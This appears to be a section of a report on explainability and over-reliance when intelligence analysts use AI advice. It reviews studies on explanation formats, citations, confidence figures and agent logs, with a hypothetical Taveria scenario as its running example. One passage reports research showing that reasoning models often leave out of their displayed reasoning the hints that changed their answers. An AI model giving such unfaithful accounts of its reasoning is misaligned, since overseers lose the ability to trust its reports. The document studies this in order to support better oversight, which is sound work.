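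The monograph also contradicts itself about whether the detailed format made analysts dislike the AI. Its findings chapter reports that explainability reduced dislike, but the discussion describes a strong emotional preference for the plain format. Hood may have mistakenly coded the plain format as the more explainable one. In the statistical model behind the claim of reduced dislike, explainability raises reported reliance by 0.37, and the plain group's average reliance was higher than the detailed group's by exactly that amount (3.72 versus 3.35). If he did reverse the coding, the detailed format increased dislike, which would fit his summary's description of grudging experts.

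### Letting people choose the format

For the experiment on choice, Hood recruited 124 current and former business analysts and editors from NGA, with almost 15 years' experience on average, to count the errors in four passages of text. The "experienced professionals" in his summary were therefore this group and the imagery analysts who counted cars. Both groups worked in fields they knew, but neither had to judge a foreign government's intentions or weigh conflicting sources.

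Hood showed everyone both formats during the instructions. He then let 62 people choose one and assigned the other 62 to a format at random. About 68 per cent of those with a choice picked the plain format.

| Format | How people got it | Number who finished | Average error in the count | Average distance from the AI's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Assigned | 14 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Plain | Chosen | 38 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
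| Detailed | Assigned | 14 | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Detailed | Chosen | 17 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

Letting people choose the format made no significant difference to accuracy overall (p = 0.15), but the effect of choosing depended on the format (p = 0.003). People who chose the plain format did better than those assigned to it, while people who chose the detailed format did slightly worse than those assigned to it, a difference small enough to be chance. "Whichever level they chose" is therefore true only in that both groups of choosers did about as well as people assigned to the detailed format.

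Even the improvement with the plain format may not come from having a choice. Good proofreaders might pick a plain number because they don't need help, and they would have done well anyway. Hood could have ruled this out by pairing each person who had a choice with someone who was assigned the same format.

Completion rates differed much more. Of those with a choice, 89 per cent finished the task, against 45 per cent of those without. Hood interprets this as greater engagement. But the people without a choice had just seen both formats and then learned that they couldn't pick, which may have annoyed them. In the car experiment, where nobody heard about an alternative, 63 per cent finished. The tasks and participants were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that some people may have dropped out because they were denied a choice they knew about.

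The dropouts also weaken the accuracy result. More than half of the people without a choice dropped out, and those who stayed may have been unusually patient or skilled. Judging by its degrees of freedom, the accuracy analysis seems to include only about 72 of the 83 people who finished, so some of the groups in the table were probably even smaller.

People with a choice reported relying on the AI more than people without one (4.1 versus 3.1 on the seven-point scale), but their answers were not significantly closer to the AI's numbers.

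It is harder to tell which format people said they relied on more. One table in the appendix gives 3.9 for the plain format and 3.3 for the detailed one. Another splits the results into four groups, and averaging those gives 3.3 for plain and 3.9 for detailed, so one of the tables must have its labels swapped. The four-group table is probably correct, because its standard error is larger for the 17 people who chose the detailed format than for the 38 who chose the plain one, as expected for a smaller group. If so, Hood's summary is right about this experiment, although the car experiment suggested the opposite.

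### Film posters and artificial experts

The finding about changing presentation for self-assessed experts and non-experts comes from two experiments with crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. Participants played film executives who looked at posters for invented films and decided whether to begin or cancel production, with advice from an AI called Artemis. They received $2, plus five cents for each decision that matched the majority view in an earlier test and minus five cents for each one that didn't.

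Hood created the experts artificially. Everyone read tips about film posters and took a quiz, but only half received tips relevant to the quiz questions. In the first experiment, people with relevant tips rated their own expertise at 5.1 out of 7, and people with irrelevant tips rated theirs at 1.6. Hood designed the tips not to influence decisions about any particular poster.

He then varied the wording of the advice. Artemis either called a film "likely" to do well or gave it a 75 per cent probability. Some participants had the same wording in the practice round and the real task. For others it changed once, between the two, although Hood's summary describes the presentation as different "each time".

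The table shows how often people followed the advice, apparently out of six decisions.

| Experiment | Group | Same wording throughout | Wording changed after practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 103 people | "Experts" | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| First, 103 people | "Non-experts" | 3.8 | 4.9 |
| Second, 157 people | "Experts" | 4.4 | 4.2 |
| Second, 157 people | "Non-experts" | 3.9 | 4.5 |

In both experiments, the change of wording affected the "non-experts" more than the "experts", though the evidence for this difference is modest (p = 0.07 and p = 0.046). In the first experiment, the change led "non-experts" to accept about one more recommendation than "experts" did. In the second, it only raised their acceptance to roughly the level of the "experts".

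Hood suggests that people who felt they lacked the skill or knowledge to cope relied on the AI when something unfamiliar happened. He concludes that they did so consciously, because their answers to a questionnaire on reliance statistically accounted for the effect. But one of the questionnaire's statements was "I accepted the provided recommendation." People who had accepted more recommendations would agree with that more strongly, so their answers don't show why they accepted them.

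The experiments can't show whether accepting more advice was a mistake, because the films weren't real and a "correct" answer was the popular one. Hood acknowledges that the participants' expertise was artificial and recommends a field study with real experts.

### Explanations when the AI is wrong

Researchers outside intelligence work have separately measured how people respond to right and wrong advice. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) began by re-examining earlier studies in which explanations had improved people's accuracy. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time on their own and 75 per cent with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87 per cent of the time, so people could have improved just by deferring to it more often.

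Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Crowd workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, or answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was correct on 84 per cent of the reviews and 65 per cent of the logic questions. About 100 people took part in each version of each task. Some saw only the AI's recommendation and confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short argument for an answer.

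On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82 per cent of the time. They were right 89 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw the words that had most influenced the AI. Explanations produced no significant gain over showing confidence on any of the three tasks. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

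The book reviews were an exception, because when the AI was wrong, people did about 5 per cent better with an explanation than with the AI's confidence alone. Most people could recognise those mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing such obvious errors taught them to rely on the AI less.

The researchers also tried explaining the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. This made people less likely to agree with these uncertain recommendations, but didn't make their final answers significantly more accurate, because someone who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. An assistant that explained the evidence for both an exercise and an assault on Sorn might have the same limitation.

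*To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an attempt to make people think before they accept advice. The researchers showed crowd workers pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four. Some people received a suggestion and explanation in the ordinary way. Others had a "cognitive forcing function", such as a wait before the suggestion appeared, which gave them time to form their own answer. The results for 199 people were:

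| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance by a quarter, but people without any AI still did much better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people with cognitive forcing also used less of the AI's good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so the figures imply that they were right on about 67 per cent of the others, compared with 72 per cent for people with ordinary explanations.

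The explanations were poorly suited to catching these errors. The AI failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate on the plate, but its explanations covered the flavour and carbohydrate content of possible replacements. People had to look at the picture again to notice the mistake.

### Whether an explanation makes checking worthwhile

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) reports five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people over-relied on the AI just as much with explanations as without. On harder mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance. Explanations that were easier to understand reduced it further, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

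The researchers conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps unconsciously. This would also explain why explanations had failed elsewhere. Reading an argument for an answer to a comprehension question takes about as much work as answering the question, so the argument saves the reader little effort.

A simple formula can express the idea. An analyst has reason to check an answer if

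p × d × L > c,

where p is how likely she thinks the answer is to be wrong, d is the chance that checking would reveal an error, L is the cost of accepting a wrong answer, and c is the cost of checking. The following figures are invented, with L and c in minutes of work.

| Situation | p | d | L | p × d × L | c | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20% | 90% | 60 | 10.8 | 25 | No |
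| A long explanation | 20% | 90% | 60 | 10.8 | 20 | No |
| A link to the source passage | 20% | 90% | 60 | 10.8 | 2 | Yes |
| The link, plus a fluent explanation that makes errors seem rare | 3% | 90% | 60 | 1.6 | 2 | No |
| The link, for someone new to the subject | 20% | 10% | 60 | 1.2 | 2 | No |
| No explanation, but a more costly mistake | 20% | 90% | 300 | 54 | 25 | Yes |

An explanation can therefore encourage checking by lowering c, as the link does. But people may also treat an explanation as a sign that the assistant is competent, which lowers p and leads them to accept answers they would otherwise have checked. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite research suggesting that the mere presence of an explanation increases trust.

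*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) also points to this risk. In its experiment with an assistant that explains itself in conversation, explanation interfaces increased over-reliance, which the researchers think was partly due to better understanding and greater trust. People who trusted the AI more relied on it more whether it was right or wrong, so their trust had no significant correlation with accuracy. This is a reason for caution about Baber's proposal that explanation should come from a conversation, because an analyst may understand an assistant better after questioning it and still accept too many of its mistakes.

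Hood's detailed format made the AI's advice take more effort to use, but accuracy improved. This is consistent with the formula if the disagreement between the six models raised p. The same explanation fits the experiment by Mercado and colleagues, in which showing an agent's uncertainty helped people reject bad plans. An assistant for the Sorn analyst might therefore do better to show that its estimates conflict than to give a polished reason for one of them.

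### Expertise and a sense of control

Expertise affects several parts of the formula. Someone who knows Taveria's navy can check a claim about landing ships quickly and is likely to spot a mistake. A newcomer may open the source passage and see nothing wrong with it. A newcomer who knows this can reasonably accept the assistant's answer, even when checking takes only two minutes. In that case, training would help more than a better explanation.

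In *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, Simkute (2024) found in reviews of earlier research that experts such as doctors often consider explanations frustrating and unhelpful and don't engage with them. They reject some as too technical and others as irrelevant to their work. An imagery analyst could have made both complaints about Hood's table of information criteria. Simkute also warns of a growing gap between new experts, who understand AI better than their subject, and older experts, who understand their subject better than AI. The same explanation could be obvious to one group and useless to the other.

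A sense of control may change how people feel about an assistant without changing how they use its answers. Hood cites research in which children solved more anagrams when they could choose the type. In his own proofreading experiment, people given a choice were much more likely to finish and said they relied on the AI more, but their answers were no closer to the AI's numbers. An agency that measured only satisfaction could wrongly conclude that its analysts were using the AI better.

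Control could still improve judgements indirectly. It may keep analysts from abandoning an assistant that would help them, and analysts who can hide details they never use may pay more attention to the rest. There is little evidence yet for either possibility.

### From crowd workers to intelligence analysts

Most of these experiments used crowd workers on short tasks. Bansal's participants spent about 17 seconds on a review and a minute on a logic question, and their answers affected a bonus of a few cents. The Sorn analyst has a week, and her answer could affect where warships go. Since higher pay reduced over-reliance in the maze experiments, analysts might check important answers more carefully than crowd workers did.

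Other differences suggest the opposite. Bansal's participants learned whether they were right after every question, so they could discover what kinds of mistake the AI made. An analyst may never find out whether a judgement was right. The AI in those experiments was also wrong on 16 to 35 per cent of questions, often enough to keep people alert. If an assistant for analysts were wrong only once in 100 answers, an analyst might go for weeks without catching an error and gradually stop looking. Deadlines would make this worse by leaving less time to check.

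More explanation doesn't always help, even when the users are professionals. Trained airport officers weren't significantly more accurate with the better-explained version of Facewise. Hood's imagery analysts did better with more detail, but only 47 of them finished, and their task, counting cars, has a correct answer that a careful person can find alone.

The crowd experiments are therefore better evidence about why people accept an assistant's wrong suggestions than about how often analysts will. Analysts, like other people, will probably check less when checking is slow and when an explanation makes errors seem unlikely. People judging plates of food followed 64 per cent of an assistant's wrong suggestions, but that figure is not a reliable prediction for analysts.

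### What to leave to the analyst

Hood recommends finding out where an assistant should give users a choice and how many options it should offer, because too many can lead to worse decisions. His results give some reason to let analysts choose how much detail they see, but most of his participants preferred a single number. If the Sorn analyst chose that format, she could hide the line stating that the search covered only 30 days, and she would be unlikely to notice it was missing. Designers should keep such limits visible in every format and let analysts decide whether to open the longer explanation.

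Letting analysts choose their settings could also conflict with another of Hood's recommendations, to standardise how assistants present their advice. He points out that staff in operations centres often switch computers between shifts. If one analyst sets a machine to show probabilities in words and the next is used to percentages, the change might influence a newcomer in the way it seemed to influence the "non-experts" in the film experiments. Saving the settings with each person's login would prevent this, because analysts would see their chosen format on any machine.

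## Language-model assistants: citations, stated confidence and displayed reasoning

Hood's participants received advice as a number or a table. A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, gives advice in fluent sentences. It can also attach a source, a confidence level and an account of its reasoning.

In 2024 SCSP found that agency managers had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarising documents. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, announced that the agency had used AI to create its first intelligence report without human involvement, according to Semafor. The CIA tested 300 AI projects over the previous year, and its planned assistants will help analysts draft assessments, verify findings and identify trends, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*.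 Neither outlet says what the automated report was about or how anyone checked it.

By September, the CIA was already giving officers advanced models, according to Ellis in MeriTalk's *CIA Seeks More Technical Workforce for China Tech Race*. One CIA system, OSIRIS, summarises open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It*. The National Security Agency plans a new AI centre that should be fully running in January 2027, according to ExecutiveBiz's *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (2026).

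Ellis has said that the CIA's AI co-workers will help draft and edit judgements but won't do the thinking. Drafting is hard to separate from thinking, because whoever drafts the Sorn judgement decides which evidence comes first and whether to write "is preparing" or "may be preparing". An editor who starts from a finished paragraph may never consider the alternatives.

Practitioners writing in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence* differ on how to divide work between analysts and machines. In *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, Debora Pfaff of National Intelligence University argues that analysts' central task is sensemaking, which includes forming hypotheses, judging between interpretations, assessing confidence and bringing out dissent. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025) proposes a closer partnership, in which people and machines collect, analyse and distribute intelligence at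 the same time. Schlickenmaier warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* (September 2026) that the intelligence community could become obsolete unless it radically changes its processes. Martin argues in the same issue that decision-makers delegate intelligence work to analysts. If so, an analyst who uses an assistant delegates part of that work again, but still answers to the decision-maker for all of it.

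### What the rules require

American rules are clearer about records and human control than about explanations. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the intelligence community's main directive on AI, requires agencies to be able to audit their AI and to trace data from input to output as far as practicable. Where relevant, agencies must design the AI so that staff can meet Directives 203 and 206. Staff must be able to review, challenge, reject or replace its recommendations, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Agencies must normally tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. The directive doesn't require a system to give reasons for an output, though an analyst could hardly challenge a recommendation without knowing something about where it came from.

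Most of the directive doesn't apply to free public tools that agencies use unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. An analyst who asked a public chatbot an unclassified question could therefore get an answer without the records required for an official assistant.

The directive's future is also uncertain. It takes its risk rules from a 2024 memorandum that the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded in June, along with "associated guidance", although ODNI still listed Directive 505 among its directives in July. The new memorandum calls for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, but none of its definitions of these terms mentions explanation. A search tool could meet all four definitions without explaining its rankings, provided the rankings were consistently good and staff could monitor and correct the tool. The memorandum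 set deadlines of 3 September for a new governance policy and 3 October for standard testing methods, parts of which agencies may classify.

Congress has separately required the Director of National Intelligence to set minimum documentation requirements for AI that agencies buy from outside. The same section of the U.S. Code calls for testing standards that cover transparency as well as performance.

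Federal News Network reports that a further standard, ICS 206-01, covers how agencies should cite public and commercial information, including AI-powered services. An example citation in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a guide from the software company Babel Street, includes the AI platform's name and the quoted prompt. That is useful, but the same prompt may produce a different answer later, so a reviewer would also need the saved answer and the model's version.

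In Britain, the defence ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) includes a principle that relevant people must understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must make the means of understanding an explicit part of the system. This comes closer to requiring transparency from the start than the American rules do. The ministry's later directive, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), puts the principle into practice. Both cover military intelligence staff, but MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are outside the ministry.

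### A real report that does not support the sentence

Suppose the Sorn analyst now has a language-model assistant that searches her agency's reporting before it answers. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. She asks whether there are any signs of ammunition loading at Dorrin, and the assistant works as follows:

1. The search software compares her question with passages from stored reports and returns the closest matches.
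2. It puts those passages, each with a number, into the text that the model receives, along with an instruction to answer from them and cite them.
3. The model writes an answer and includes the passage numbers, which it generates in the same way as the other words.
4. The interface turns each number into a link.

The assistant answers, "Ammunition lorries have arrived at Dorrin (Report 17)." Report 17 exists and comes from a human source with good access, but the passage reads, "Before loading, ammunition lorries would normally reach Dorrin two days ahead." The model has reported the source's description of a routine as something that had happened. Since loading would favour the hypothesis that Taveria means to seize the island, this error could move the judgement from "unlikely" to "likely".

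A link to Report 17 doesn't expose the error by itself. An analyst could confirm that the report exists, comes from a good source and mentions ammunition at Dorrin, and still miss the error. If the interface displays the passage beside the assistant's sentence, she can compare "would normally reach" with "have arrived" in a few seconds. The passage has to be long enough to include the condition, which a snippet running from "ammunition lorries" to "Dorrin" might leave out.

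*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025) reports serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and wrong attributions, in 31 per cent of AI assistants' answers to questions about the news. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four popular assistants. The assistants searched the open web, so the rate could be quite different for one that searches a controlled collection of reports.

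A cited passage can also support a sentence without having produced it, because a model may answer from what it learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) estimated that up to 57 per cent of the citations tested were unfaithful in this sense. For a report on Sorn, this matters less than a false citation, because the analyst can still rely on a passage that supports the claim. It matters more when she wants to know whether new reporting changed the assistant's answer, since the answer may have been the same without it.

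### What people do with citations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, separates the effects of explanations and sources. The researchers first watched 16 people think aloud while answering factual questions with a language model's help. They then ran an experiment with 308 people, varying whether the model's answer was right and whether it came with supporting details (an explanation) or sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources made them rely less on wrong ones.

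In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues found that people trusted answers more when they came with citations, even randomly chosen ones. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. A link can therefore raise trust even if nobody opens it, which is a good reason to show the cited passage on the screen rather than behind a click.

A second model can also check automatically whether each cited passage supports its sentence. Suppose a draft has 40 sentences, two of which have false citations, and the checker flags 90 per cent of unsupported sentences and 10 per cent of supported ones. On average, it will flag 5.6 sentences (1.8 unsupported and 3.8 supported), so about a third of its flags will be correct. The analyst can then read about six passages instead of 40. But there is a 19 per cent chance that the checker will miss at least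 one of the two errors (1 − 0.9²), and she may look less closely at sentences it hasn't flagged. For a claim as important as ammunition loading, she should read the passage even if the checker hasn't flagged the sentence.

### What a stated confidence measures

A designer can get a confidence figure from a language model in at least three ways, and each measures something different. The model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so software can combine the probabilities of the words in the answer. The prompt can also request a confidence figure, which the model generates like the rest of its text. Or software can submit the same question many times and count how often the answers agree.

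If the assistant drafts the sentence about the lorries ten times and nine drafts state that lorries have arrived, agreement is 90 per cent. But every draft starts from the same passage, so wording that misleads the model once may well mislead it nine times. The figure measures the assistant's consistency, not whether Report 17 supports the sentence or whether the source was telling the truth.

A confidence figure is calibrated if answers marked "90 per cent" are right nine times out of ten. An agency can test this where it knows the answers. If the assistant marks 100 ship counts "90 per cent" and 70 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points, and engineers can adjust its confidence figures. They can't do the same for judgements about Taveria's intentions, because too few of them have known outcomes.

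The assistant's figure is also neither a likelihood nor a confidence level as Directive 203 uses those terms, so software that translated it into "very likely" would repeat the error that the score of 0.82 was likely to cause. A safer label would state what the software measured, for example "9 of 10 drafts agreed".

In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared models' internal confidence with people's estimates of whether the answers were right. People overestimated the answers' accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved. This is evidence that wording that expresses uncertainty can help, provided the system has a usable measure of its uncertainty.

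Making people more cautious about advice doesn't necessarily make them better at judging when to follow it. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 people to answer logic questions or estimate quantities in images, first alone and then with a language model's advice. A warning, highlights on uncertain parts of the answer and advice that left the answer implicit all reduced over-reliance. But they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance, because people also rejected good advice. The earlier experiment on cognitive forcing with pictures of food found a similar pattern.

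A low confidence figure might lead the analyst to check the false citation by opening Report 17, but a high one would give her a reason not to. A confidence display is therefore a weak defence against false citations.

### Displayed reasoning and the process behind an answer

Many current models write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Developers train them to do this by rewarding correct final answers, and the steps affect the result because the model uses them as input as it continues. Some suppliers show users the full text, while others show a summary written by a separate model. An analyst who sees the summary is reading a description of a text that may itself be an incomplete account of what happened inside the model.

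Pfaff notes that a language model asked whether it can reason will respond that it generates patterns but not new knowledge. That answer is poor evidence of whether it can reason, because the model was trained on text in which people make such statements about language models, and it could produce one without any access to its own workings.

To test the faithfulness of models' written reasoning, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Unfaithful explanations, which left out the hint, were longer on average than faithful ones, so an analyst can't take a long explanation as a sign of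 an accurate one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without hints by asking paired questions, such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. Some models answered "yes" to both and gave plausible reasons each time. This pattern appeared in 13 per cent of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

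The same model therefore looks unreliable in one experiment and almost perfect in the other. The hint experiment counted only cases in which an outside influence had changed the answer, whereas the paired-question experiment tested for contradictions across a large set of ordinary questions. No single faithfulness rate describes a model, and a supplier who quotes one should say which test produced it.

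*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the independent evaluation group METR, is more encouraging. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything about it, but METR used hints too complicated to follow without written reasoning, and that reasoning almost always revealed that the model had used the hint. Displayed reasoning may therefore be more accurate for long calculations than for quick preferences. Much of what an analyst needs explained, such as why the assistant believed one source over another, is closer to a preference. All these figures also come from models that suppliers have since replaced, so an agency would need to repeat the tests on the model it buys.

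In the Sorn case, for example, the analyst might write, "We think this is an exercise. What does the reporting suggest?" The assistant answers that an exercise is most likely, and its displayed reasoning cites two sensible grounds, the ministry's announcement and last autumn's training. But if she deletes her first sentence and asks again, and the assistant now answers that a seizure is more likely, her own opinion decided the first answer. The displayed reasoning would have led her to count that answer as independent support for her view.

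Displayed reasoning might happen to expose the false citation. If it quotes Report 17 in full, the analyst may notice the words "would normally" and catch the error. But if it reads, "Report 17 confirms that lorries have arrived, a recognised sign of loading", it repeats the error and gives the analyst a further reason to believe it.

People may also misread reasoning that is accurate. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg asked people which earlier step in a model's reasoning had affected a later one. The researchers knew the answers because they had changed steps and measured what happened. People chose correctly 29 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected from guessing. The order and tone of the text suggested causal links that didn't match how the model had used it.

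None of these experiments included intelligence analysts. Analysts routinely compare claims with sources, so they might catch more false citations than members of the public do. They might also be more easily impressed by a paragraph written in the style of an intelligence report. The experiments do not show which effect would be larger.

### Putting conflicting evidence on the screen

An assistant can be designed to look for evidence against a hypothesis as well as for it. In the simplest version, the software runs a separate search for each hypothesis, and a model labels every retrieved passage as supporting the hypothesis, contradicting it or neither. For Sorn, the screen might show the sentence about lorries next to a note on Wednesday's satellite image: "No vehicles visible at the ammunition pier."

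This would give the analyst a strong reason to open Report 17, even if the interface hid the passage. She would still have to find out which item was wrong, because lorries could have arrived after the satellite passed over. If the sky had been cloudy on Wednesday, the false sentence would have appeared without any conflicting evidence.

Labels can reveal conflicts, but they can also create false ones. Software that ignores dates might label "six landing ships on the 3rd" and "four landing ships on the 12th" as contradictory, though both can be true. A model might also hide a conflict by labelling the ministry's announcement and a newspaper's summary of it as two items in favour of an exercise. An assistant that has to fill a column headed "Evidence against" may exaggerate a weak report to fill it. Designers should let the assistant leave the column empty and have it state what it searched.

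In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Those contradictions were flaws in the text that nobody had designed as a warning. Depending on them would be unwise, because a model that writes more consistently would give users fewer such clues even if its answers were no more accurate.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had people check factual claims using search results, a model's explanation, or the model's arguments for and against the claim. People were faster with a single explanation than with search results, but they relied on it too much when it was wrong. Showing arguments on both sides reduced this over-reliance but did not make people significantly more accurate than search results alone did. This suggests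 that retrieved passages should be the main display for an analyst and that generated arguments should point to them.

### What an agency can build around a model it buys

An agency that buys a model from a supplier usually can't change how the model computes an answer or see all the text it learned from. But the software around the model determines which passages the model receives, what happens to its output and what is kept afterwards. Most of the features useful for catching the false citation are in that software.

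| Part the agency controls | What to record or show | Question it can answer about Sorn |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval record | Search terms, date limits, databases, passages found and passages passed to the model | Did the assistant receive the report on last autumn's exercise? |
| Source links | The exact passage beside each sentence, with its origin and date | Does Report 17 describe an event or a routine? |
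| Generation log | The full prompt, including hidden instructions, the model's version and settings, and the answer | Did the analyst's own opinion appear in the prompt? |
| Record of human review | What the analyst accepted, changed or rejected | Who approved the sentence about the lorries? |
| Interface | Search limits that stay visible, and confidence labels that state what they measure | Does "90 per cent" refer to drafts or to events? |
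| Tests | Errors planted in drafts, and repeated runs with passages removed | Does deleting Report 17 change the answer? |

The last test needs several runs because a language model may word an answer differently each time. Suppose the assistant states in 18 of 20 runs that lorries have arrived. If the figure drops to one in 20 without Report 17, the report probably caused the claim. If it only drops to 17 in 20, something else did, perhaps another report or the wording of the question. The agency should delete other passages in turn before it decides what caused the claim.

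Agencies can use contracts to address some problems that software can't solve. The June memorandum directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for explanation as well as security, because test results for one version of a model may not hold for the next. An agency could keep a fixed set of 200 sentences paired with passages, half of which don't support their sentences, and run its automatic checker on the set before accepting an update. It could also ask the supplier for the full reasoning text instead of a summary, though it would still have to test whether that text is faithful.

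The record has to stay with the work as it passes from person to person. Daniel Suitor, of the software company Legion Intelligence, gives an example in ExecutiveBiz's *Legion's Daniel Suitor Talks AI in the Intelligence Cycle* (2026). An analyst who pastes only the body of a report into an assistant knows what she left out, but her reviewer doesn't. If the omitted part stated that the source had heard everything second-hand, an accurate summary could still mislead the reviewer. Suitor's company sells to this market, so he has an interest in the demand for such records, but the problem exists regardless. The Cipher Brief goes further and proposes that a searchable log of the analyst's steps should replace the finished document as the main product.

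Such logs are worth stealing. In November 2026, news organisations reported a cyberattack on an unclassified system that the CIA and ODNI used for open-source research. According to IBTimes UK's *CIA Hack Linked to AI Tool the FBI Warned About* (2026), security specialists warned that analysts' searches could reveal which countries and military developments interest the United States, and where its blind spots are. Taveria could learn a lot from a week of searches about Dorrin without reading any secret reports. Agencies can limit the damage by storing logs apart from the search tool, restricting who can read many analysts' records together and setting a date for deletion, though each measure makes a later inquiry a little harder.

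### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a program in which a language model chooses an action, such as running a search, reads the result, and chooses again until it decides the task is finished. The analyst could ask one to assess whether Taveria is preparing to seize Sorn and return an hour later to a ten-page draft. She may then need to check any of the choices the model made while producing it.

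A misreading can do more damage in a multi-step task than in a single answer. Suppose the agent misreads Report 17 at step 2 and writes in its notes, "Ammunition lorries have arrived." Because of that note, at step 3 it searches for other preparations for an attack and skips the reports on past exercises. At step 7, another agent summarises the notes. The final draft cites both Report 17 and the summary, which look like two sources even though the summary draws on the first agent's note about Report 17.

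If the analyst spots the false citation and deletes the sentence, the rest of the draft will still reflect a misdirected search. She needs to know which later steps depended on step 2 so she can correct the note and rerun those steps. CISpaces marks the conclusions that are no longer supported when an analyst withdraws a piece of evidence, and an agent's record would need similar links between notes, searches and sentences.

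The record should also include what the agent decided not to pursue, why it stopped, anything it did outside the document, such as requesting new images, and when it took each step. If collection and analysis run at the same time, as *Emergent Intelligence* envisages, a report that arrives at noon may be missing from a search at 11.55 but appear in one at 12.05.

Analysts don't have time to read all of this. If an agent runs 30 searches and each returns 50 results, an analyst who spends a minute on each result would need 25 hours to look through all 1,500. A better display would start with the main judgement and show the few notes that would change it if they were wrong. The note about the lorries would be near the top, with the passage from Report 17 beside it.

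Agencies may want a second agent to check the first agent's work, since the CIA expects its assistants to verify findings as well as draft them. If the second agent reads only the first agent's notes, it will find that the draft matches them, even where the notes misstate the original reports. It needs to start from those reports, and the analyst needs to be able to see which ones it opened.
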